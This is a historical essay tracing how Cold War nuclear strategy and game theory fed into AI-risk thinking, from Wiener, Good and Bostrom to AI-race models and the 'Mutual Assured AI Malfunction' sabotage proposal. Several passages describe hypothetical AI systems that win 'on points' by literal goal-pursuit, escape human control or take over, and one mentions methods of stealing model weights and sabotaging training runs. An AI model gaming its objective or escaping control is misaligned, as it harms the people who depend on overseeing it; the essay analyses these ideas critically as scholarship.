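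In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) drew his clearest warning from a checkers program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. The program scored each legal move on several factors, such as the pieces it would gain and how freely the other pieces could move, and chose the move with the highest score. From time to time it reviewed past games and reweighted the factors to fit the games that had ended in wins. By Wiener's account, such a program could beat the person who wrote it after 10 to 20 hours of play.

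Wiener concluded that designers could stop understanding a machine's tactics while remaining, in theory, in charge of it. They might be able to switch it off but not know that they needed to, because it acted faster than they could follow.

He then imagined armies using a learning machine to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The machine would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to teach it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" but destroyed the country. This is the criterion problem that RAND's economists had found in bomber studies, applied to a machine that learns.

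Wiener also thought game theory was a poor guide to war. Von Neumann's method has each player prepare for the opponent's best possible reply. People can do this in noughts and crosses but not in checkers, and it isn't always wise. Wiener argued that Nelson beat the French and Spanish fleets because he knew how inexperienced they were and took risks that would have been foolish against a perfect opponent.

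In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Norbert Wiener retold a horror story in which a couple wish on a magic monkey's paw for £200 and receive it from their son's factory as consolation for his death. Wiener expected learning machines to carry out requests just as literally. He wrote that there were no experts in atomic war, because nobody had fought one in which both sides used the bomb, and that officers and missile companies had reasons to prefer low estimates of the damage. He doubted that "failsafe" devices would give much protection, since engineers can design them only for dangers they have already recognised. He also suspected that some officials liked machines because they could blame a machine for a terrible decision.

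Samuel had replied to Wiener's 1960 article within months. He argued that a machine has no will and produces nothing that people have not put in. He was right that his program had no purposes beyond the one he gave it, but this does not answer Wiener's point. The machine in the war game also does what its rules reward, and the disaster happens because people failed to foresee what their own rules implied.

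Wiener carried ideas over from nuclear planning as a critic of it, and AI researchers have used his work. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's best-known textbook, often quotes his advice to be "quite sure" that the purpose put into a machine is the one people really want. But some of the people who worried most about AI discovered Wiener's work late. *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early debate about AI risk took place, describes being "struck by the strong overlap" with ideas already familiar there.

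### Good's last invention

The fear of superior machines is older than Wiener's article. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, traces it back at least to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that machines might come to think better than people. Turing imagined keeping them subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments.

The statistician I. J. Good worked under Turing on German codes during the war and spent most of the next two decades in secret government work. In a 1965 paper, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is such an activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us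 how to keep it under control".

Good's argument leaves out how hard each improvement would be. If every step takes much more work than the one before, a machine could surpass all human designers and still improve slowly. People who expect an intelligence explosion have to show that the machines' ability would grow faster than the difficulty of improving them, and Good did not show this.

Good was hopeful at the time, and opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine soon. He later wrote a note, dated 1998 and quoted in James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), in which he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by the machines. That view is close to the current worry about an AI race.

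flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post that quotes the paper, picks out its thanks to a typist "of IDA". This was the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit adviser to the Pentagon, and Good worked in its codebreaking division in Princeton. So he wrote a founding paper on AI risk while employed by a defence institute much like RAND. But his trade was codes, and nothing in the argument depends on nuclear strategy.

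Good shared a theory of probability with later writers on AI risk. He was a leading Bayesian, who treated probabilities as degrees of belief that a person should revise as evidence arrives. According to an account in Gizmodo, Good did not believe in God but gave God's existence a small positive probability, because no evidence could have moved him from zero. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of existential risk studies, Beard and Torres (2024) find the same rule among effective altruists, who use it to justify assigning probabilities to events nobody has seen. Good and the effective altruists both got the rule from Bayesian statistics.

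### Bostrom's Cold War precedents

Beard and Torres date existential risk studies as a unified field to a 2002 paper by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom. Earlier writers had mostly taken one danger at a time. Bostrom put them all under one heading and gave existential risk its usual definition, which counts lost potential as well as extinction. He sorted the outcomes into four kinds:

- bangs, in which a sudden disaster ends intelligent life from Earth
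- crunches, in which humanity survives but can never develop further
- shrieks, in which a few of the possible advanced futures come about, and poor ones
- whimpers, in which an advanced civilisation slowly loses what was worth having

Bostrom's rule for action, "maxipok", was to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. He distinguished it from maximin, which chooses the action whose worst result is least bad. Maximin is central to von Neumann's theory of two-player games, but by 2002 students of philosophy or economics could learn it without reading about military strategy.

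The paper uses the Cold War mainly as evidence of danger. It repeats President Kennedy's reported estimate that the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and even. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought AI risk to a wide audience, draws on the period more directly. It says that I. J. Good might have been the first to set out the essentials of the intelligence explosion. It also discusses the years when only the United States had the bomb, and names von Neumann and Bertrand Russell among those who favoured using it to threaten the Soviet Union. Bostrom wanted to know whether a government with a decisive lead would use it to take control of the world, and American policy in those years was the best precedent he had.

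The strategists' vocabulary appears most clearly in a 2019 paper in which Bostrom asked what kinds of invention could destroy civilisation. He called one kind "safe first strike", meaning a technology that lets a powerful state gain by attacking before its rival can. Wohlstetter's team had feared a surprise attack on American bombers that would leave the United States unable to retaliate. Bostrom applied this concept from nuclear strategy to inventions in general.

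In the same paper, Bostrom blamed the danger on a world with little preventive policing and little global government. Von Neumann had made a similar point in 1955, describing a world too poorly organised for its technology. Without evidence that Bostrom took the idea from von Neumann, we can only call this a resemblance.

### The people who feared the bomb

Beard and Torres identify two groups of forerunners to the field, writers of speculative fiction and scientists alarmed by their own subjects. RAND does not clearly belong to either group.

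Some of the alarmed scientists had built the bomb. In June 1945 the Franck report, written by a group in Chicago, warned of a nuclear arms race and argued against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. Four months after Hiroshima, members of the same circle started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which put the Doomsday Clock on its cover in 1947. In 1955 Russell, Albert Einstein and others issued a manifesto warning that hydrogen bombs might end the human race. The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met and, according to Beard and Bronson, did background work for treaties on nuclear tests, the spread of nuclear weapons and biological weapons.

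RAND's analysts advised the Air Force on nuclear weapons, often in secret. The Chicago scientists studied the same weapons, but they thought governments would act responsibly only under public pressure, so they set out to create it. AI researchers who sign open letters about extinction, or resign and talk to the press, are behaving like the Chicago scientists.

The link is well documented at Cambridge, where the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the programmer Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. Rees had written *Our Final Century* (2003), which Beard and Torres class as a scientist's warning in the atomic scientists' tradition. Beard, a researcher at the centre, wrote a history of that tradition with Rachel Bronson, who ran the *Bulletin* at the time. The Future of Life Institute, which has organised several open letters on AI, gave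 its first award in 2017 to Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who helped prevent the launch of a nuclear torpedo in 1962.

Existential risk researchers have ended up closer to the planners, however, on whether to prepare for disasters as well as try to prevent them. Many alarmed scientists opposed civil defence and similar protections, partly because they doubted that these would work and partly because protection might make governments less careful. Herman Kahn of RAND campaigned for shelters. Researchers at Oxford have since argued for combining prevention, response and preparation for recovery. Kahn would have agreed, but this may not reflect his influence, since any engineer might reach the same view independently.

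Nuclear weapons also shaped the philosophical case for reducing existential risk. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because the last 1 per cent could have had descendants for a very long time. Effective altruists built much of their case on this argument. Kahn had also compared nuclear wars, in a 1960 table that ranged from 2 million American deaths and a one-year recovery to 160 million deaths and a hundred-year recovery, to show that some were much worse than others. But he was asking how a country could survive a war, whereas Parfit was asking how much worse extinction would be than a war with survivors.

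Environmentalism was another part of the field's background, from Rachel Carson's warning about pesticides to *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which used a computer model of the whole world to argue that growth would reach its limits within a century. This rival source also drew on Cold War work, and people who disagreed completely about nuclear weapons could learn modelling in the same places. The book's modelling method came from Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer who had led the design of a computer for the Air Force's air-defence network. Richard Turco, who gave "nuclear winter" its name, worked at R&D Associates, a defence consultancy founded by former RAND physicists.

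The most immediate source was transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the first institute devoted to the dangers of superintelligent machines, both held this view and began with high hopes for technology. But the inventions they hoped for also looked the most dangerous. By 2002 Bostrom was describing a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. The engineer Bill Joy had proposed giving up such research in 2000. Transhumanists could not easily accept that, so they needed a way to develop the technology safely.

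Some ideas also passed through science fiction. In 1863 Samuel Butler wrote about machines displacing humanity. Wiener later cited him, and Good said it was sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. Stanley Kubrick studied Kahn's work before directing *Dr Strangelove*, and the film brought Kahn's ideas to many more people than any of his own books did. Bostrom has warned that stories also mislead, because a dull catastrophe makes a bad novel and so seems less likely than it is.

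### How historians explain the field

Beard and Torres divide existential risk studies into three overlapping waves with many of the same people. The first wave formed around Bostrom and the Future of Humanity Institute, which he founded at Oxford in 2005. It combined transhumanism with the view that the best future is the one with the most well-being. Its researchers took their method from the alarmed scientists. They identified a cause, traced the steps from it to disaster, and looked for a step to block.

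Effective altruists led the second wave from about 2009. They brought money, expected utility (usually called expected value), Bayesian probability and surveys of experts. Beard and Torres note that these methods had long histories before the field adopted them. Most of RAND's tools entered the field during this wave, through economics and philosophy departments, half a century after RAND's analysts had used them.

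Researchers in the third wave, which has Cambridge as one of its centres, object to studying each danger separately. They ask what makes societies vulnerable, since a small shock can bring down a fragile system. One of them, Karin Kuhlemann, complains that the field prefers "sexy" risks, which are sudden, technological and easy to assign to one discipline, over slow ones such as soil loss. Nuclear war fits that description almost perfectly. If researchers learned from the bomb what a catastrophe looks like, they may expect AI to fail in the same sudden way.

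Beard and Torres worked in the field they describe, and Torres has become one of its fiercest critics, so their account is partly an argument about how the field should change. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, after several years of conflict between the institute and the philosophy faculty.

Thomas Moynihan's *X-Risk* (2020) starts earlier, tracing the idea of human extinction back to the Enlightenment. He distinguishes extinction, which would end all meaning, from an apocalypse, which gives history a meaning. He argues that people could not worry about extinction until they stopped assuming that the universe would always contain minds like theirs. On this view, the nuclear planners came late to the subject. Moynihan explains well why people came to fear extinction, but not why those who fear it now use expert polls and scenarios.

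Jenny Andersson's *The Future of the World* (2018) shows how researchers at RAND and similar institutes turned the future into something for experts to forecast and manage, and how critics such as the Austrian writer Robert Jungk fought for a future that the public could imagine and argue over. Beard and Torres trace the study of the future to H. G. Wells, who proposed a science of it around 1901. RAND's staff later developed several of the techniques that people went on to use.

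Andersson's history supports critics who think the field of AI risk inherited a technocratic approach. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who are among these critics, also call the field undemocratic. They are right that a small group of experts, many of whom know one another, has framed much of the discussion. It is harder to show that the field inherited this approach, because small groups of experts tend to form around any new technical subject. The atomic scientists, who wanted the public involved, were also a small group of experts.

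### Open Philanthropy and RAND

The best-documented links between RAND and work on AI risk are recent, and influence ran in both directions. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, became the largest funder of work on AI risk. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

Luke Muehlhauser compiled a timeline of early ideas about AI risk in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), while he was running Yudkowsky's institute. Later, as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, he asked whether anyone had ever forecast well ten or more years ahead, since the organisation was spending money on the basis of such forecasts. The old studies he examined included *The Year 2000*, by Kahn and Anthony Wiener, whose technology forecasts he scored. In a 2019 report he found that most long-range forecasts were too vague to score, gave no probabilities,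 or had no simple baseline to beat. He used the Cold War forecasters' work as evidence of how well such forecasting performs.

Jason Matheny's career links these institutions. He published a paper in 2007 on the cost-effectiveness of reducing the risk of human extinction, and worked at Bostrom's institute. He then joined a US intelligence research agency, where he managed a programme of forecasting tournaments before becoming the agency's director. In 2019 he founded a centre on security and technology at Georgetown University with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. He later worked in the White House, and became RAND's president in July 2022.

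In December 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biological security. The money was a few per cent of RAND's annual revenue, far less than the Air Force's share in the 1950s, but it paid for a large part of the work in this area. *Politico* also reported that RAND staff had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and that some employees feared for RAND's reputation for objectivity.

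RAND's results have not always matched the donor's fears. In a study published in January 2024, some teams planned a biological attack with a language model and others without one, and the researchers found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The models dated from 2023 and were far weaker than today's. In 2025 another team asked whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They judged that extinction would be extremely hard to cause by any of these means, but they could not rule it out.

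*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report from May 2024, is the work closest to RAND's old studies. It lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and describes five levels of security, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. Wohlstetter's team also began with a valuable asset and asked how an enemy would reach it. Both studies came from RAND, but that does not prove that its staff handed the method down over seventy years, and security engineers everywhere ask the same question.

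### Which links are borrowings?

| Link | Evidence | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's "singularity" and Vinge's | Vinge quotes Ulam's recollection | Documented borrowing of the word |
| Wiener's warning and AI alignment | Russell quotes it; others found it late | Documented borrowing, from a critic of the planners |
| Good's intelligence explosion and Bostrom's | *Superintelligence* credits Good | Documented borrowing, from a codebreaker |
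| First strike in nuclear strategy and in Bostrom's 2019 paper | Bostrom uses the strategists' term | Documented borrowing |
| Atomic scientists and the Cambridge centre | Rees's book; a joint history with the *Bulletin*'s head | Documented borrowing, from rivals of the planners |
| Kahn's forecasts and Open Philanthropy | Muehlhauser scored them | Documented borrowing, as test data |
| Bayesian probability in Good and in effective altruism | Both use the same theory | Common ancestor |
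| Von Neumann and Bostrom on a badly organised world | Similar arguments | Resemblance |
| Kahn's and Parfit's graded disasters | Similar comparisons | Resemblance |

Few of the documented borrowings come from people who planned nuclear war, and none is evidence that anyone adopted systems analysis as a whole. The planners' assumptions could more easily have reached people worried about AI through mathematics that both groups used. In 1948 Helmer asked Arrow whose values go into the expected utility formula when the player is a country, but someone who learns the finished formula from an economics textbook doesn't encounter that question.

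## What did game theory carry from nuclear deterrence into arguments about an AI race?

Game theory is the clearest example of mathematics that both nuclear strategists and people worried about AI have used. It gave them simple games that show how rivals can reach a result neither wants, and a theory of how threats work. People who model an AI race have mostly used the games. The theory of threats came more directly from nuclear strategy. In 2025 three authors openly copied nuclear deterrence when they proposed that the great powers threaten sabotage to stop one another from building a superintelligent machine. In all of this work, the advice depends on the payoffs an analyst chooses, and the mathematics can't show whether those payoffs are accurate.

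### From minimax to the Prisoner's Dilemma

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. For example, a bomber can take a northern or a southern route, and the defender has enough fighters to guard only one. Each side should choose by tossing a coin, because its opponent could exploit a predictable choice. The bomber then gets through half the time, and neither side can do better by changing its own plan. In 1928 von Neumann proved that every zero-sum game between two players with a finite number of moves has a solution like this. His result is called the minimax theorem because each player minimises the most that the other can win. The theorem does not apply to nuclear war, which is not zero-sum because both sides can lose.

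In January 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at RAND, tested a game that was not zero-sum. The players were Armen Alchian, the economist who later warned about systems analysis, and John Williams, who ran RAND's mathematics department. In each round they chose without talking to each other, for these payoffs in cents:

| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
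| **Alchian cooperates** | Alchian ½, Williams 1 | Alchian −1, Williams 2 |
| **Alchian defects** | Alchian 1, Williams −1 | Alchian 0, Williams ½ |

Alchian and Williams each earn more by defecting, whatever the other does. But both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone. Later that year the mathematician Albert Tucker named the game the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a story about two prisoners who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does.

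Alchian and Williams played 100 rounds. Roth's *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (1993) reports that if both had always defected, Alchian would have earned nothing and Williams 50 cents, and if both had always cooperated, Alchian would have earned 50 cents and Williams a dollar. Alchian actually earned 40 cents and Williams 65. Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* reports that Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78. These counts and the earnings imply that both cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in 14.

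Alchian disliked earning less than Williams and defected regularly. Williams, who called him a "stinker" in his notes, would punish him and then try cooperating again. Healy (2026) notes in *Incentivized Experiments* that the spells of cooperation grew longer each time. Both men cooperated in every round from 83 to 98. Alchian defected in round 99, and both did in round 100, when neither could retaliate.

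Flood and Dresher took this as evidence that people do not play Nash equilibria, and in *Some Experimental Games* (1958) Flood suggested that they tend to split the difference instead. Nash replied that the two men had really played one long game. In such a game, each player can threaten that if the other defects once, he will defect in every later round. If nobody knows when the game will end, two players who make that threat can cooperate in equilibrium. Nash was surprised only that they had not cooperated more. One pair of colleagues can't settle the matter, but Nash's reply explains why the Prisoner's Dilemma is less hopeless between countries that expect to deal with each other for a long time. It also explains why some people find an AI race so alarming. If the first country to build a superintelligent machine will dominate the others permanently, they will have no chance to punish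 it afterwards for defecting, just as neither player could punish a defection in round 100 of the experiment.

### Schelling on fear and threats

Thomas Schelling, an economist who spent a year at RAND in the late 1950s, studied games that mix conflict with common interest. A player in these games often wants the other side to predict correctly what it will do, for example that it will fight if attacked, whereas a player in a zero-sum game wants to be unpredictable.

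*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) applied the same approach to wage negotiations, nuclear threats and "taking the right of way from a taxi". Its central idea was commitment, by which a bargainer can gain from giving up a choice. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so an enemy can't scare it into retreating. This works only if the enemy finds out in time that the bridge is gone.

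Schelling also explained how two sides that both want peace could start a war. In his example, a homeowner with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But as Isaac (2018) explains in *Strategy as Intellectual History*, the burglar may fear that the homeowner will shoot, and so want to shoot first. The homeowner can work this out and so has the same reason to shoot first. The burglar can work that out too, and so on.

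Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two perfectly rational players could multiply each other's fear of attack. In a simplified version with invented numbers, suppose each country starts with a 10 per cent chance of attacking for its own reasons, then adds half the chance it sees of the other attacking. Each country's chance rises from 10 per cent to 15, then 17.5, and settles at 20. If each adds nine-tenths of the other's chance instead, the figure climbs to 100.

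A small reason to attack may be harmless or disastrous, depending on how strongly each side reacts. A side whose missiles can survive a first strike reacts less strongly, because it can wait without losing them. Wohlstetter's team wanted American bombers to survive for much the same reason. Schelling's reasoning also implies that Americans are safer if Soviet missiles can survive too.

Threats have a different problem, which is that they sometimes fail. In the second edition of a 1960 book, *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) points out that someone who makes a promise has to pay if it works, while someone who makes a threat has to pay if it doesn't. A government may therefore do better to threaten a risk of war than a certain war. Suppose it wants to keep a rival out of a disputed city, with these made-up payoffs:

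- If the rival stays out, the government gets 1 and the rival gets 0.
- If the rival takes the city and nothing happens, the government gets 0 and the rival gets 1.
- If the rival takes the city and war follows, the government loses 20 and the rival loses 9.

A threatened chance of war, q, deters the rival if (1 − q) × 1 − q × 9 is below zero, which means q must be above 10 per cent. Now suppose the threat has a 10 per cent chance of failing anyway, perhaps because the rival never understood it.

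- Threatening certain war is worth (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −20) = −1.1, which is worse than making no threat.
- Threatening an 11 per cent chance of war is worth (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0.11 × −20) = 0.68.

Schelling described a "threat that leaves something to chance," which a government makes by starting something it can't fully control, such as sending warships close to the enemy's. His example is a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver speeds up until a crash is a real danger, and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. If the car were safe below sixty and certain to crash at sixty, the driver would have no credible threat. The threat depends on speeds at which a crash is possible but not certain, and the driver has to share that risk.

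Herman Kahn described the opposite extreme in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). His doomsday machine was a computer that would automatically set off enough bombs to kill everyone on earth if the Soviet Union did something forbidden. It is the most extreme form of commitment, since nobody can back down. It also leaves nothing to chance, so everyone dies if the threat fails. If human extinction counts as a loss of a billion on the scale above, the machine is worth building only when the chance of failure is below about one in a billion. Kahn used the machine to show that a deterrent has to be controllable as well as frightening, and did not want anyone to build it. In *Dr Strangelove*, the machine fails to deter anyone because the Soviet government has built it but not yet announced it.

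### A race between AI teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so caution slows a team down. The winning team's safety level is the probability that its AI works; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

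A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If µ = 2, e = 1 and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, a team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point (1/µ). This gain must be multiplied by the team's safety level, because a win is worthless if the AI fails. The cut also adds one percentage point of risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway.

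With two teams, each would have won half the time, so cutting safety loses it half a point. It can never gain more than that, so both teams stay perfectly safe. With five teams, each would have won only a fifth of the time, so it loses only a fifth of a point. The teams keep cutting until safety falls to 0.4, where the gain (0.4 × ½) is also a fifth and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. A team in a crowded race takes more risks because it will probably lose if it doesn't.

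Knowledge changes the choices. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. When everyone's capability is public, what matters is the leader's margin over the second team. At e = 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of just 0.3, while one who is a full point ahead can afford to be perfectly safe. With µ still at 2, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

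| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Teams know only their own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised that information increases the risk. The increase is large with two teams, but only seven percentage points with five bitter rivals. Having fewer teams or less enmity lowers the risk in every column here. But having more teams can lower it if skill matters much more than cutting corners (µ = 10, e = 1) and teams know only their own capability. The risk is then 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five, because the best of five is unlikely to be weak enough to cut corners.

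The model supports merging teams and building trust between them. It also seems to support secrecy, but according to the paper, secrecy makes trust harder to build. The percentages mean little because the model assumes that safety always costs speed, that everyone agrees how dangerous the AI is, that there is one race with one winner, and that each team thinks like a single person. Some safety work also makes an AI system more useful, and a team that expects this has less reason to skimp on safety.

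None of the paper's seven references is to a nuclear strategist, although one is to Good's 1965 paper on ultraintelligent machines. The model and the strategists' games both draw on Nash's equilibrium, but nothing in the references suggests that the modellers learned from the strategists.

### What if the race is a stag hunt?

Many people who want their country to race have something like the Prisoner's Dilemma in mind. If the rival holds back, racing wins, and if the rival races, holding back is fatal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute the payoffs. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of intellectual work. They start with the numbers that a supporter of racing might accept and revise them:

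| What the two sides do | Our payoff, according to supporters of racing | Our payoff after the revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 5 |
| We race, they hold back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| We hold back, they race | 0 | 0 |

They lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both countries race, because hurried developers are more likely to lose control of their systems and frightened governments are more likely to start a war. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring lasting dominance. Rivals can steal or copy the leader's model or attack its project, and the leader may lose control of the model. They raise the payoff from 3 to 5 when both hold back, because countries that cooperate can also make AI safer.

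The result is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but racing is still the best reply to a rival who races.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument relies on the last revision more than they suggest. Before that revision, a government whose rival holds back gets a payoff of 3 whether it races or holds back. Racing is then never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so a cautious government would still race, even though they conclude that racing no longer dominates. Their case therefore depends on cooperation bringing benefits of its own, which is plausible but is much of what they set out to show.

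If the AI race is a stag hunt rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma, the advice to governments changes a good deal. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, a government should race whatever it believes about its rival, and only penalties strong enough to change the payoffs can stop it. In a stag hunt, the better choice depends on what the government expects its rival to do. With the revised payoffs, holding back is better if the chance that the rival will also hold back is above one in three. Inspections and visible restraint can raise that chance, and speeches about winning the race can lower it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers is meaningful, and the threshold does depend heavily on the exact values. If the payoff for being left behind is −10 instead of 0, the government needs to be about 85 per cent sure that its rival will hold back.

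Schelling's burglar and homeowner are also in a stag hunt, so their shared preference for peace is not enough to guarantee it, though it does make reassurance worth trying. Whether an AI race has these payoffs depends largely on the technical question of whether the winner could control what it had built. A government that expects its own superintelligent machine to escape its control has little to gain from finishing first.

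### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A government that can't trust its rival to hold back may try to force it to. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a version of deterrence for this purpose. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the situation in which neither nuclear power can attack without suffering destruction in return. Their reasoning goes like this:

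1. A state that rushes to build superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or fails. If it controls the machine, it can dominate them. If it loses control, everyone is in danger.
2. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it finishes.
3. They also have the means. They can spy on the developers, use insiders or hackers to spoil the training of the system, attack the datacentre's power or cooling, or as a last resort bomb it.
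4. The state can't easily protect the project. An underground datacentre might take three to five times as long to build, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.
5. Each state expects this, so none makes an open bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the AI superpowers are already in such a standoff, but that governments need to keep it stable. They want states to agree on the order of escalation, from spying to missiles, and to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes. They also recommend building datacentres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them.

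Some papers on an AI race borrow openly from the Cold War, citing Kahn and modelling their proposals on nuclear precedents. One precedent is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to retaliation.

But MAIM is closer to preventive war than nuclear deterrence is, because states threaten to stop a project that has not yet done any harm, rather than to punish an attack after it has happened. The precedents for such preventive action are mixed. As Hendrycks and colleagues mention, American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm later damaged Iranian centrifuges, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons.

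Critics doubt that states could see what their rivals were doing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI also improves through better algorithms and chips, and that developers may learn to train systems across many sites. A dangerous project might therefore not need one enormous datacentre that a satellite can find. Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer. They think spying is easy at present, because a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would expose most AI companies. They also think the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, and that AI inspectors might one day check a rival's code on site and report only whether it broke the rules. The point about spying is convincing for now, but companies that expect sabotage will improve their security. The AI inspectors are speculative, as Hendrycks and colleagues admit.

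Deciding what should trigger an attack is even harder. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without human help. AI's share of the research can grow with no obvious point at which a rival should act. They acknowledge that defining thresholds is one of the "wicked" problems that governments will have to keep revisiting, but this leaves the proposal incomplete, since a state can't avoid crossing a threshold that nobody has defined. Both sides also have to believe in the standoff, and a government that thinks superintelligence is harmless or far away will not expect an attack.

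The most serious objection is that sabotage could lead to war. If developers become good at stopping hackers and traitors, a rival will have only missiles left, and it might fire them at the wrong datacentre because it has misread the activity inside. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states should develop better cyberweapons so that nobody needs missiles, and that an agreed order of escalation would make each step easier to interpret. Schelling's hitchhiker example partly supports them, because it shows that a threat works better when small steps come before the disaster.

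Schelling also noticed that a government may have to show how its weapon works to prove that a threat is real, which helps the enemy defend against it. This is a serious problem for cyberweapons, because a state that demonstrates a secret way into a rival's datacentre will soon lose that access. Hendrycks and colleagues favour attacks that leave few traces, and observe that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide them. But they also want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge. If developers blame a failed run on a software bug, the attack has delayed them but hasn't deterred them from starting again.

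Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as a way to gain time and push states towards inspections, and don't expect it to last for decades. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that it might slow a race, but can't tell whether it would make nuclear war more or less likely. They add that states in such a contest would want AI systems that are good at overpowering an adversary, which are not the ones they would choose for safety. They also cite other critics, including Iskander Rehman and two colleagues, all strategists at RAND. Sabotage could probably delay a large and visible project, but the case that it would keep the peace is much weaker.

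### Did game theory make strategy more warlike?

S. M. Amadae, a political theorist, argues in *Prisoners of Reason* (2015) that game theory helped to move American policy from mutual assured destruction towards plans to fight a nuclear war and prevail. A purely rational government would gain nothing by destroying an enemy's cities after losing its own, so it would not retaliate. A rational enemy knows this and does not believe the threat. A government that accepts this reasoning will look for threats it would actually carry out, such as limited strikes on military targets, and will want enough weapons to prevail at each stage. Amadae connects this reasoning with a directive President Carter signed in 1980, calling for more flexible nuclear options. She also argues that analysts who treat the Prisoner's Dilemma as the normal form of conflict will expect betrayal and prepare to dominate.

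She has found a real weakness in the theory. If deterrence requires a leader to promise something irrational, that is awkward for a theory of rational choice. Schelling answered that a leader needs only to create a risk of losing control, which strikes many people as a bad way to run a nuclear arsenal.

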